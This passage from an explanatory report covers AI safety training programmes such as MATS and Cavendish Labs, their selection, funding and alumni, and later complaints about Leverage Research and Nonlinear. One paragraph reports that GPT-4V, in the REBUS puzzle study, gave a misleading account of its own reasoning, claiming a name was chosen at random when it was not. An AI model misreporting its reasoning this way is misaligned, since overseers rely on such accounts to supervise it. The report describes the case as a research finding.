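Fellows also get a computing budget for experiments on AI models. For the January 2027 intake, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and $8,000 for others. The summer 2026 budget was $12,000 per fellow, and Kidd said most people spent far less. Fellows have to justify what they spend, so the new limit probably matters only for a few expensive projects.

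Each fellow meets a mentor, usually an established researcher, for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through the programme and present their results at a symposium at the end.

Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's support can then apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months. MATS accepts about 80% of applicants. Those accepted receive $7,680 a month plus housing and computing costs, and can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely. MATS could therefore support a fellow for nearly 15 months, slightly longer than the EA Hotel's current maximum stay.

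### From application to offer

MATS offered places to 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026, the latest intake with published figures. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers in this table.

| Stage | People left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | — |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | An AI language model |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | Mostly scores from a language model |
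| Got a test or interview | 519 | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one mentor team | 189 | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | Mentors' rankings |

Most applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems. MATS based 50% of their score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It multiplied the research mark by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the mentors' work.

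Suppose a physicist and an AI researcher both get 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical ability and 6 for soft skills. The AI researcher receives full credit and scores 7.35. The physicist scores 5.75 if the model rates their experience as distant. This gap makes some sense when a mentor needs useful work within 12 weeks, but it puts career changers at a disadvantage, and MATS says it wants to find people the usual routes overlook. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways for people to reach the mentors without a high enough score.

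Applicants who get this far apply to "streams", each run by one or more mentors. The mentors read applications, set tests, hold interviews and rank the people they want. Neel Nanda, for example, who studies the inner workings of AI models, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem. For the January 2027 intake, applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer.

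About a third of applicants pass the automated stages, and mentors make the final decision on those. A language model marks the answers, but applicants must not use one to write them unless a form allows it, because MATS wants to find out what the applicants themselves can do.

MATS's selection process isn't very good at predicting how highly mentors will rate the people it admits. MATS (2026) reviewed several intakes and found that a timed coding test predicted who would get in, but not their later ratings. Across three intakes, the information in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, nearly all of whom had done well in selection, so the test may still be useful for screening out weak programmers. But the choice between the last person admitted and the first person rejected probably involves a lot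 of luck.

### How people get in

MATS posts its calls for applicants on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and has recently begun advertising on podcasts and at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Many people take a short course before applying. Kidd recommends the one run by BlueDot Impact, partly because some mentors expect applicants to know the main arguments about AI risk. One MATS staff member spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and moved into AI safety after taking BlueDot's courses and AI Safety Camp.

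Local groups, some near universities, offer another way into AI safety research. CAISH, a group in Cambridge, England, ran a part-time programme in 2026 that began with a week in person and continued remotely for 8 to 10 weeks. Students and people with jobs could take part without giving up their studies or work.

In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual academic and company routes and warns that most accept applications only briefly. MATS's latest application window was open for less than three weeks. People who follow relevant forums are more likely to hear about it in time to apply.

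Personal contacts matter too. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those without one. Much of the gap may reflect experience, since people with such referees have often already worked in the field. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, having such a referee only weakly predicted success. Still, people from other industries first have to find a way to meet these referees.

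Applying again may also help. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have improved since their last attempt, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied.

Kidd thinks an applicant's best evidence is a finished piece of work and a reference from someone the mentors trust. Formal qualifications matter less. About 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a PhD. The median fellow is 27. Requirements differ a lot between streams. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, wants people with a strong mathematical background, while many other mentors mainly want good programmers.

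### Who is left out

People of any nationality can apply. The programme arranges J-1 visas for those who need them to come to the United States and suggests the London office to anyone who can't get one, but it doesn't help with British visas. An applicant who needs a visa for both countries may only be able to take part remotely, if a mentor agrees.

Twelve weeks away from home is difficult for many parents and carers. In its published terms, MATS promises housing for the fellow but doesn't mention partners or children. It considers remote places case by case, particularly for people with family obligations, but remote fellows miss much of the daily contact with other researchers, which MATS regards as a core part of the programme. MATS also sometimes lets exceptionally strong applicants work 20 hours a week, though fellows in the United States on a J-1 visa can't work part-time.

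The stipend solves much of the money problem that the unpaid Santa Clara residency had. But it doesn't replace a permanent job, and fellows can't be sure of an extension when they accept a place.

Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* reported in 2026 that Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year. He wanted to reduce the risk from AI, so he took a fellowship at Pivotal, another AI safety non-profit, for a third of the pay, or about $65,000 a year. MATS's main stipend is equivalent to about $83,000 a year, plus housing and most meals, but lasts only 12 weeks.

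Khoriaty's choice is good evidence that some people will give up a lot of money to work on AI safety. It is weaker evidence about people who support relatives or have large debts, who may care just as much but be unable to take the pay cut.

### Who pays, and how much

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025.

| Donor | Amount in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
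| Coefficient Giving | $15.45 million | 74% |
| Good Ventures | $4.56 million | 22% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $450,000 | 2% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $289,000 | 1% |
| Others | $141,000 | Under 1% |

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied about 96% of the funding, so "billionaire-funded" accurately describes MATS, even if some of Coefficient Giving's grants came from other donors. In 2024, the two funders supplied only about 65% of the $6.2 million MATS received. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, MATS's fiscal sponsor until that year, provided another $1.5 million, some of which may have come from earlier donations intended for MATS.

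When raising money for the 2026 programmes, Kidd told donors that each additional fellow cost $40,800. That is nearly $15,000 a month, or about ten times the EA Hotel's stated 2026 budget per resident. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MATS, because the EA Hotel pays few stipends and doesn't give each resident a mentor and a research manager. MATS has since raised its stipend by $4,200, which would bring the cost per fellow to about $45,000 if nothing else changed.

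The average cost per fellow is probably higher than the cost of adding one more, because an extra fellow doesn't require another office or director. Donations in 2025 came to roughly $100,000 for each of the 200 or so fellows MATS could take in a year. But some of that money may have paid for extensions or later intakes, so the figure is only a rough guide to spending per fellow.

### Constellation and the companies' own fellowships

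Former MATS staff helped relaunch the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a non-profit with a shared workspace in Berkeley. Astra also trains AI safety researchers, and it can place them in an office that people in the field already use. MATS has to find both desks and housing for each new group.

Constellation also provides desks for an OpenAI programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend and mentors from OpenAI, and can work at Constellation or remotely. They can use OpenAI's public models but not its internal systems.

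Anthropic's programme gives American fellows $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. The stipend is $2,250 a week more than MATS pays, which should more than cover rent in Berkeley, so free housing alone is a weak reason to choose MATS. But MATS offers a much wider choice of mentors, including people at non-profits and competing companies.

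### Where alumni go

By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni. It reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. In January, when MATS had 446 alumni, Kidd had put the share working in the field at 80%, including independent researchers living on grants.

The alumni who founded organisations may be the strongest part of MATS's record. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS. Alumni also started Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training.

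The share of alumni who join AI companies is harder to determine. A 2025 MATS survey lists all 18 respondents from one recent intake as working at a leading AI company, but it also lists 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation. Either the categories overlap or the analysis contains a mistake, so the survey doesn't provide a reliable figure. Only 123 alumni responded, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

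Better figures exist for alumni who work on capabilities, or making AI more powerful. An earlier alumni report by MATS listed three, two of whom were helping to train new models at Anthropic. Someone from MATS has since said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If about 75% of alumni work in safety, this implies that roughly 9% work on capabilities. The share employed by AI companies must be higher than that, because these figures class safety researchers at companies such as Anthropic under safety.

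### Are donors training staff for AI companies?

Some people in AI safety think MATS has become too useful to the companies whose risks it is meant to reduce. In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one reader suggested that MATS's mentors and selection process might produce fellows who disproportionately want to join those companies. According to MATS's description of its Anthropic stream, fellows often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research.

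One of critics' two main worries is that safety research helps companies build more powerful AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important safety work, but argues that a company will use any such work to advance capabilities if it can. This is probably right, though companies can also use research that outsiders publish. Working outside these companies therefore helps most if the researcher chooses different questions or keeps dangerous results private.

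The other worry is that AI companies get help with research and an extended chance to assess possible recruits, while donors pay for nearly everything except the companies' product credits and staff time. The companies' listed gifts to MATS consist of credits for using their products: $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025, $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026, and an undisclosed amount from the start-up Thinking Machines. Their staff also give time as mentors, which may well be worth more than the credits.

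Companies could reimburse MATS for the $40,800 when they hire a fellow. They could easily afford it, since Kidd estimates that even a junior engineer at a leading company earns about $350,000. But MATS would then earn money by sending people to companies instead of non-profits, which would worsen the critics' first worry.

Kidd accepts that safety research can speed up AI, and says all safety work is capabilities work to some extent. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Kidd is unsure whether it sped up AI unnecessarily, and thinks someone else would soon have invented it anyway.

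Kidd's main argument is that companies will build very powerful AI because there is so much money in it, and are more likely to make it safe if doing so is cheap. He also argues that governments that want to regulate AI will need safety methods that already work. Although these companies employ MATS graduates, Kidd calls the race between them reckless and thinks governments will have to slow it down.

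MATS can also point out that its alumni include eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher. Assuming every safety researcher does an equal amount of good, the alumni would do harm overall only if one capabilities researcher undid the work of more than eight safety researchers. Someone from MATS thinks it would take perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel out one new safety researcher.

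This calculation depends heavily on what counts as safety work. If half of the eight mainly make a company's products easier to sell and achieve nothing for safety, the break-even point falls from eight to four. If those four also speed up dangerous AI, the break-even point falls further. MATS could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many alumni work at each company and what they do there.

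Critics also complain that some recent fellows know or care little about why AI might be catastrophic. Kidd admits that selection puts little emphasis on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and that this may be a weakness. Some people at MATS seem to share the concern. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* mentions a memo by Chris Ackerman that calls for stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety. Stricter filtering might mean fewer fellows leave for capabilities jobs, but it would also favour applicants who know what selectors want to hear.

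### How the choice of mentors shapes research

MATS affects which questions people study mainly through its choice of mentors. For the winter 2024–25 intake, 87 people applied to be mentors, and they wanted 223 fellows in total. MATS expected to have only 80 places, so many proposed projects had to go without a fellow.

A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates the mentors. MATS then makes some adjustments to keep a range of subjects, because it thinks the committee may be biased. In January 2026, about 27% of the programme was evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and 26% was interpretability, which studies how they work inside. Governance accounted for about 10%.

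Kidd says the committee has tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its members work in governance. He thinks good governance research is harder to do, and points out that other fellowships specialise in it. Both explanations are reasonable, but the committee's members are established researchers, and they may also find it easier to recognise good work that resembles their own. If enough fellows later become mentors and committee members, an early preference could last a long time.

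Mentors differ in how much freedom they give fellows. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a cybersecurity stream where the mentors assign the direction, and a biosecurity stream where fellows can largely choose their own project. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out before saying which they prefer. Fellows can pitch projects too, but a new researcher may hesitate to turn down an experienced mentor's idea.

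Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes projects at MATS and similar programmes as bets on what new researchers should work on. The programme's short length favours projects that produce results quickly. Fellows want a paper or a working tool to show employers, and they need a strong project to win an extension. One mentor has tried to counter this by choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce something.

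A longer stay could also help. MATS has opened a residency for up to 30 people a year, with the next intake due in early 2027. Kidd had planned it as a one- to two-year programme for senior researchers, who may be better placed than a new fellow to pursue a question the committee would overlook.

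## Cavendish Labs and short residencies

In January 2023 a group of young researchers, partly inspired by the EA Hotel, announced Cavendish Labs, an institute where they planned to live together while working on AI safety and pandemic prevention. They named it after its location, Cavendish, a small town in rural Vermont, and joked that they hoped eventually to win more Nobel prizes than the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge University's physics department. The town was much cheaper than the locations used by MATS, which rents rooms and desks in some of the world's most expensive cities.

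### A house in the country

Some of the founders had lived in Vermont during the pandemic and found it a good place to think. In its announcement, Cavendish Labs praised the woods, the dark night skies and what it called one of the lowest costs of living in the United States. The last claim is doubtful for Vermont as a whole, but one founder told a reader that their place for the summer cost less than $1 per square foot a month. Habryka's estimate for owning Lighthaven was more than four times as high, though it included upkeep.

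The founders planned a cross between a small liberal arts college and a research lab, where they would live and work on different floors of the same building. To avoid becoming isolated, they would visit Boston, a little under three hours away, at least once a month. They would also invite a rotating group of visitors and keep working with researchers elsewhere. The building wouldn't be ready until late spring, so they started out in Berkeley and Rhode Island.

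The visitors probably did more to relieve isolation than the trips to Boston. Travel takes up much of a day trip, which leaves enough time to meet people but not to work through a hard problem with them. A guest who stays for a week can read drafts and argue about them over dinner. But the residents of a remote house have to persuade each guest to come, while researchers in Berkeley often meet by chance.

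Some readers liked the idea of a community far from Berkeley. One, writing two months after FTX collapsed, thought Cavendish could become one of the main centres of AI safety if Moskovitz lost his fortune as other billionaires had.

The research plans were broad for a small household:

- On AI, the founders wanted to find guarantees about how a system will behave when it learns by trial and error. They expected the most powerful AI to come from a version of this method in which the system also learns to predict its surroundings.
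- On pandemics, they wanted to understand how far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that may be able to disinfect the air in occupied rooms, works on a molecular level and whether it is safe.
- They also wanted to design a cheap platform for LAMP, a method of detecting a virus's genetic material, so that people could easily test for many viruses at once.

### Fellows and funders

Cavendish Labs (2023) invited fellows to come at any time between 1 June and 10 December of that year. It offered food, housing and $1,500 a month, slightly less than MATS now pays in a week. Applicants needed a technical background but no experience in AI safety or biosecurity.

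Foreign applicants had a harder time. Cavendish Labs told a reader that people from countries in the US visa waiver programme, or with a business visitor visa, could probably come as independent researchers. It could cover their travel, food and housing but couldn't pay them a stipend, so they would have needed savings, like the fellows in Santa Clara in 2009.

The institute's funding is only partly clear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $88,000 from Tallinn for general support, given on the recommendation of Lightspeed Grants. This amount would pay for about 58 monthly stipends. If food and rent cost as much as the stipends, it would support five people for about six months.

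Tallinn's grant was part of a funding round in the second half of 2023, so it probably arrived after the first fellows. Cavendish Labs already had some money by then, because it had awarded its research director, Andrew Gritsevskiy, a $50,000 grant in 2022. The source of that money is unclear. A reader asked about funding under Cavendish Labs' announcement on the EA Forum and apparently got no answer. "Billionaire-funded" is therefore at most partly accurate.

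### Picture puzzles and what came after

*REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's clearest product, a set of picture puzzles for testing AI models. Four of the five main authors worked at Cavendish Labs, which paid two of them through a research grant. The fifth was at MATS.

A rebus uses pictures and letters to spell out a word or phrase. For example, a picture of a forest followed by a bowl of gumbo minus the letter O gives "forest gumb", or the film *Forrest Gump*. The researchers made 333 of these puzzles and gave them to 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, solving 42% overall but only 7% of the hardest ones. Seven people, who could search the internet but had at most five minutes per puzzle, solved 82% of those they tried.

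Newer models have long surpassed those in the study, so the scores matter less now than how the models explained their answers. One puzzle showed the actress Sharon Stone minus 6.35 kilograms, or one stone, and the answer was Sharon, a town in Massachusetts. OpenAI's GPT-4V declined to identify the woman for privacy reasons, then suggested assuming that she had a common name "such as Sharon". When the researchers questioned it further, it still said it had picked the name at random. This matters for AI safety because people supervising a model may rely on its own account of its reasoning.

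Other achievements are harder to credit to the house. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Gritsevskiy (2025) lists $25,000 in prizes from two AI safety competitions, won in 2022 with two colleagues who also joined Cavendish Labs. The Vermont building was not ready then, and the prizes suggest that the founders were already capable researchers. Gritsevskiy also co-wrote a NeurIPS 2024 paper on hidden backdoors in language models while holding posts at both Cavendish Labs and MATS, and the paper fits the work Gritsevskiy was doing at MATS.

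By January 2025 Gritsevskiy was studying for a PhD in Wisconsin, though still listed as research director of Cavendish Labs. In *Some things I've done*, Gritsevskiy (2025) reported living in San Francisco that May and working at RunRL, a start-up. *Launch HN*, a September 2025 post by the user ag8, names RunRL's founders as Andrew and Derik. Derik is probably Derik Kauffman, another *REBUS* author.

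RunRL sells a service that trains AI models to do better at any task a customer can score. Critics of MATS worry about safety researchers who end up making AI more capable, and RunRL looks like an example. But some customers have used it to design antiviral drugs, which is close to the institute's other aim.

There seems to be no public announcement that the Vermont house has closed, and it is unclear whether anyone still lives there. Departures easily disrupt a small household because the same few people do the research, raise the money and recruit the next fellows. MATS can replace a mentor or a manager without much trouble, but Cavendish Labs would have found it much harder to replace two founders.

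### A few days at someone else's site

Other organisers bring people together for a few days or weeks at a site someone else owns, which avoids running a house. ML4Good, whose British branch began at the EA Hotel, runs eight-day courses for about 20 people at a time. It planned four for September and October 2026, one in Britain and three in France (ML4Good, 2026). Teaching, food and lodging are free, but participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it.

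Two of the four courses were for people with some technical background, and the other two covered policy, strategy and related work. ML4Good looks for applicants who have taken a first step into AI safety, such as an online course, and want to move towards a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project. Its alumni have gone on to MATS, the European Commission and Britain's AI Safety Institute, among other places. These examples show that good candidates attend the courses, but not how many alumni find such positions or how many would have found them anyway.

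BlueDot Impact, which runs the online course that Kidd recommends, held an even shorter programme. BlueDot's *Context Week* describes four days at Lighthaven, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, for 24 people, some exploring AI safety and others already working in it. They read original sources on AI's abilities and risks, discussed them in small groups and debated assigned positions. They also wrote about futures they would like to see and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI.

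The rest of the programme was about careers. Each participant drafted a memo on their options, open questions and possible next steps, and discussed it with facilitators, people in the field and other participants. Hosting the group for four days at Lighthaven's opening prices would have cost between $9,600 and $24,000.

Four days is too short for much research, but it may be long enough to change someone's plans. BlueDot could test this by asking participants to write a career memo before they arrive and another on the last day. Six months later, it could check which plan each person had followed. If the two memos were nearly the same, the stay probably didn't change their plans much, even if they enjoyed it.

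Short stays also suit people who can't spend 12 weeks at MATS or even a month at Inkhaven. Someone with a job can use annual leave for an eight-day course, and eight days of childcare is easier to arrange than three months. Short stays suit teachers too. ML4Good invites people who work in AI safety to teach a course as a break from their usual jobs.

Some residencies get part of their money through Manifund, which gives chosen experts, called regrantors, a budget each to spend on projects they think are worthwhile. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $15,000 from the AI researcher Richard Ngo for the Groundless Alignment Residency 2025 and $5,000 for the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar in March 2026. At Lighthaven's opening prices, $15,000 would cover hosting ten people for 6 to 15 days, and $5,000 would cover 2 to 5 days.

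These are fairly typical sums for the scheme, which made 146 grants averaging about $14,000 in its latest funding cycle. Small grants suit short residencies because organisers can try an idea without first persuading a large foundation. But $5,000 won't pay salaries for many organisers as well as food and beds, so these programmes may also need volunteers or other donors.

### Retreats for donors

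Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants, holds retreats where the donors are the main guests. In September 2024 it and the Astralis Foundation ran the Nordic AI Safety Summit in Stockholm. According to Longview's *Community*, 25 Nordic philanthropists spent two and a half days with technical experts and leaders from non-profits and governments. They discussed AI safety and governance, especially the need for action in Europe, and saw demonstrations of deepfakes and bioweapon design that the presenters had previously shown only to heads of state.

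A research residency gives people time to do research or learn how to do it, while a donor retreat tries to influence the funding available for other people's later work. Donors hear from specialists, question them and meet others who are considering similar gifts. They may also find it easier to support an unfamiliar cause if they know others will too. One guest who gave $1 million would provide more than 11 times Tallinn's grant to Cavendish Labs.

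Longview quotes guests who found its events useful. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks, says the conversations and contacts at one workshop advanced his organisation's work. But Longview chose which comments to publish, and most praise the event without describing what the guest did afterwards.

Longview's public description of the Stockholm summit doesn't list the guests, the non-profits that took part, the cost or any money that donors pledged. Outsiders therefore can't tell which organisations had the chance to impress 25 potential funders, or whether anyone there argued that the risks were exaggerated or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

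Some of this privacy is justified. Wealthy people may stay away if attending means hundreds of charities will write to them, and organisers should not publish a demonstration of how to design a bioweapon. Neither reason applies to the names of the non-profits or the total that donors gave. Longview could publish both a year later without identifying any donor.

### Renting or buying

A programme that rents its venue can stop after one attempt. BlueDot called Context Week an experiment, and had no building to maintain or sell when it ended. An owner has to pay for a building even when it is empty, and may lose money selling it, as Effective Ventures did with the abbey.

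Whether buying makes sense depends mostly on how many days a year the building is full. Suppose a group of 24 can rent a site for $175 per person per day, or $4,200 a day. The organisers could instead borrow $2 million at 5% interest to buy a similar site and spend $150,000 a year on staff and upkeep. Owning would then cost $250,000 a year, plus any loss when they sell. The table shows how many full days a year would make buying as cheap as renting if they sell after five years.

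| Fall in the building's price | Yearly cost of owning | Full days needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | 60 |
| 20% | $330,000 | 79 |
| 60%, as at Wytham Abbey | $490,000 | 117 |

The figures are invented, but they suggest that organisers of short programmes should usually rent. Context Week filled four days, and the four ML4Good courses would fill about 32 days. One building also couldn't serve both Britain and France.

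Owners also tend to need more money after the purchase. In the round in which Tallinn gave Cavendish Labs $88,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $275,000 from him for Wytham Abbey, which also received grants from Good Ventures. At the abbey's running costs, $275,000 would pay for only about four events.

Renting also has risks beyond the booking problems that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to pay for the abbey. A landlord can raise the rent, and laboratory work, such as the diagnostic tests that Cavendish Labs wanted to develop, is hard to move every few weeks. A tenant who can't pay the rent has to leave, whereas the EA Hotel, which owned its building without a mortgage, could cut back when donations fell.

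People who rent Lighthaven also benefit from risks that Lightcone and Tallinn took. If Lightcone had to sell the campus, its clients could go back to hotels and conference centres, but they might pay more or get a less suitable venue. A group that wants to live together for longer than a few weeks may be safest starting with a lease of a year or two, so the residents can find out whether they work well together before anyone buys a house.

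## Complaints about groups that live and work together: Leverage Research and Nonlinear

A live-in household can give up its lease if the arrangement stops working, but a single unhappy member may find it much harder to leave. The same group may supply that person's job, housing, friends and references, and they can lose all four at once by leaving or complaining. Someone who falls out with a manager in an ordinary job still has a home, and probably some friends who have never met the manager.

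This can keep people quiet even if nobody threatens them. A resident who complains about a manager may have to eat breakfast with that manager the next day, and any witnesses are probably friends of both. AI safety is also a small field, so the next employer or grantmaker may ask the same few people about the resident. A typical resident of the EA Hotel risks less by complaining, because the charity provides a room but not a job. Staff who live there depend on it for both, and burnout among them has been a recurring problem.

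Former members have made serious complaints about Leverage Research and Nonlinear, two groups whose members lived and worked together. In both cases, others who were there dispute much of what the critics say.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders started Leverage Research in 2011 with several people from EA and rationalist circles. They lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland, California. The original organisation, now usually called Leverage 1.0, broke up in 2019. Most of the staff left, and Anders ran a successor under the same name.

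Laurenson wrote in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (2026) that Jaan Tallinn was one of Leverage's funders. Two critics of the group mention other rich donors: Today in Tabs' *Over Leveraged* (2026) describes Leverage as funded by Peter Thiel, and Morris wrote in *Crying Through the Walls* (2026) that its money came from the same billionaires who funded the wider rationalist scene. Members also founded a cryptocurrency, Reserve, partly to raise money for the group. "Billionaire-funded" therefore seems at least partly accurate, but it is unclear how much each donor gave.

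Leverage mostly studied psychology, and AI was at most a small part of its work. Its ties to the AI safety community came more from shared donors, friends and recruits than from a shared research subject. A comment on *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* (2021), a former manager's history of the group, quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute, welcoming Leverage on LessWrong. Muehlhauser was glad to see another organisation working on existential risk and rationality training, among other things, but had concerns about its research methods.

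The best-known description of life at Leverage is *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, published in September 2021 by an anonymous writer who had befriended several members but never belonged to the group. According to the writer, perhaps half the members lived in an apartment building that Leverage ran near Lake Merritt in Oakland. Nobody had to live there, but the group particularly encouraged new members to move in. Members signed agreements that stopped them from publishing almost anything, and one was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics.

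The writer also reported that members knowingly signed up to be subjects of experiments on their minds and on the group. Anders had invented a technique called charting, which resembles some kinds of psychotherapy and aims to change people's beliefs and moods. Paid members were expected to have sessions with a "trainer", who judged their work and gave them something close to therapy.

Combining those two roles is risky even if every trainer means well. Therapy works best when people can talk freely about their fears and doubts. A member who doubted the quality of Leverage's research would have had to admit this to someone with influence over their job, or hide it from the person who was supposed to help them. If the member also lived in the building, they had little chance to talk it over with anyone outside the group.

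### What former members reported

The anonymous writer knew some former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought Leverage had been a deeply worthwhile experiment. Some outsiders said that charting with a coach had helped them greatly, while some members who did a lot of it reported feeling detached and fragmented in ways they found hard to reverse. In October 2021 a former researcher published a long account of her time at Leverage, which one reader found significantly more damning than the anonymous post.

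Two former employees disagreed with the anonymous writer in the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. One denied the writer's claims that managers trained the people they managed and that Leverage literally planned to take over the government. This person remembered kind colleagues and the best intellectual environment of their life, and said the worst part had been hostility from EAs and rationalists, including hate mail. But they also knew of at least two colleagues who had seriously bad experiences.

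These accounts may all be honest. Leverage was large and fairly decentralised, so one trainer may have kept the roles of manager and therapist apart while another did not. The anonymous writer had asked at least three former members to check the post, but later removed "facts" from its title after a reader objected that the word made personal impressions look like settled truth.

Leverage also helped run a residential programme for outsiders, the Pareto Fellowship. About 20 fellows, mostly of undergraduate age, stayed at the Leverage house for around three months in the summer of 2016. Some of the teachers came from Leverage and others from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and runs conferences. One fellow wrote in the same comments that the programme seemed to include social and psychological experiments that the fellows had not given informed consent to.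 Some fellows didn't know Leverage was involved until they arrived.

The fellow thought most participants had found the programme really useful, but also "weird and sketchy" and possibly harmful. Several later took jobs at Leverage. Whatever the training was like, organisers should have told applicants who would house and teach them, since a 20-year-old who has already travelled to California can't easily go home.

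### Leverage's replies

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined Leverage in 2019 to handle its communications, blamed much of the distrust on how little it had explained its work. Its researchers preferred to do more research rather than write up results, and the longer they did this, the harder their work became to explain. Staff sometimes felt attacked when outsiders asked questions, and may have become defensive.

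After the anonymous post, Leverage admitted that it had made mistakes in its information policy, which had made ordinary conversations with outsiders harder than intended. It also said it was very concerned about harm from psychological experiments, and promised to publish warnings with any techniques it released. It ran its own inquiry into members' experiences and published a report in April 2022.

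*Threads Roundup*, a summary of the 2021 discussion, lists four intermediaries whom former members could approach if they didn't trust Leverage. This was sensible, but one of the four had also written to former members about the inquiry, so he may not have seemed very independent. The same summary likens the agreement members made when the group dissolved to a non-disclosure agreement enforced by social pressure. People who had promised their friends discretion might well have stayed silent even when invited to talk to an inquiry.

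The fullest history is Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, published on 1 July 2026. Laurenson recorded sixteen interviews with Anders, paid professional fact-checkers and let nobody in the story read it in advance. She is friends with many former members, and Anders had encouraged her to write about the group. She withdrew the article from *New York Magazine* because she felt the magazine's version would be subtly hostile to them.

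SFF gave Laurenson $35,000, more than twice her estimate for fact-checking and other costs. The fund distributes money from Tallinn, who also funded Leverage, so he indirectly paid for her history of the group. Laurenson says she has never dealt with Tallinn and was told he had no part in the grant.

Oliver Habryka, a former Leverage intern, thought almost everything in Laurenson's history was literally true but that it emphasised the wrong things. *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, an EA Forum post, quotes his complaint that she left out how Leverage placed spies in other organisations and tried to take over CEA. He also said that several people had clearly had psychotic breaks at Leverage, and that the history was too dismissive of the former researcher's account. Laurenson does discuss psychotic breaks, and says she restored those passages so that nobody would copy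 Leverage's methods without knowing the risks.

Fact-checkers can confirm that each sentence in an account is true, but not that the writer chose the right facts to include. Habryka has his own history with Leverage and may judge it harshly. Still, a friend of the group and one of its critics both describe serious psychological harm, so it is reasonable to believe that some occurred. They disagree mostly about how much of it was Leverage's fault.

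### Nonlinear

Nonlinear has a much closer connection to AI safety than Leverage Research does. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded it in 2021 to start and support projects in the field. They and Spartz's brother Drew lived together and moved between rented houses around the world once or twice a month. Some staff worked remotely, while others travelled and lived with the founders.

*Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023), by Ben Pace of Lightcone, is the main public complaint about Nonlinear. According to Pace, Emerson Spartz paid for most of Nonlinear's work with money from earlier internet businesses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $599,000 in the first half of 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave $15,000. Nonlinear was therefore only partly funded by billionaires.

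Pace heard about the complaints while deciding who could use Lightcone's Berkeley offices. In March 2023, shortly before the offices closed, Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit for a week. Woods's references were positive, but someone else passed on second-hand reports that former employees felt exploited and feared retaliation. Pace let the pair come because he thought people could easily abuse a system that banned visitors over vague anonymous reports. On the first day of the visit, another person in the office told him that two former employees had had terrible experiences.

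Pace then spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. He interviewed 10 to 15 people, read messages and bank records, and talked to the founders for about three hours. The two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had travelled with Nonlinear in the first half of 2022. Pace published his findings in September 2023 and paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money. He warned readers that he had gone looking for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

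The founders had asked for a week to collect their evidence and threatened to sue Lightcone if Pace didn't wait, but he published anyway. They did not sue, but in December Nonlinear posted a long rebuttal with an appendix of about 200 pages. The table compares some of the main claims.

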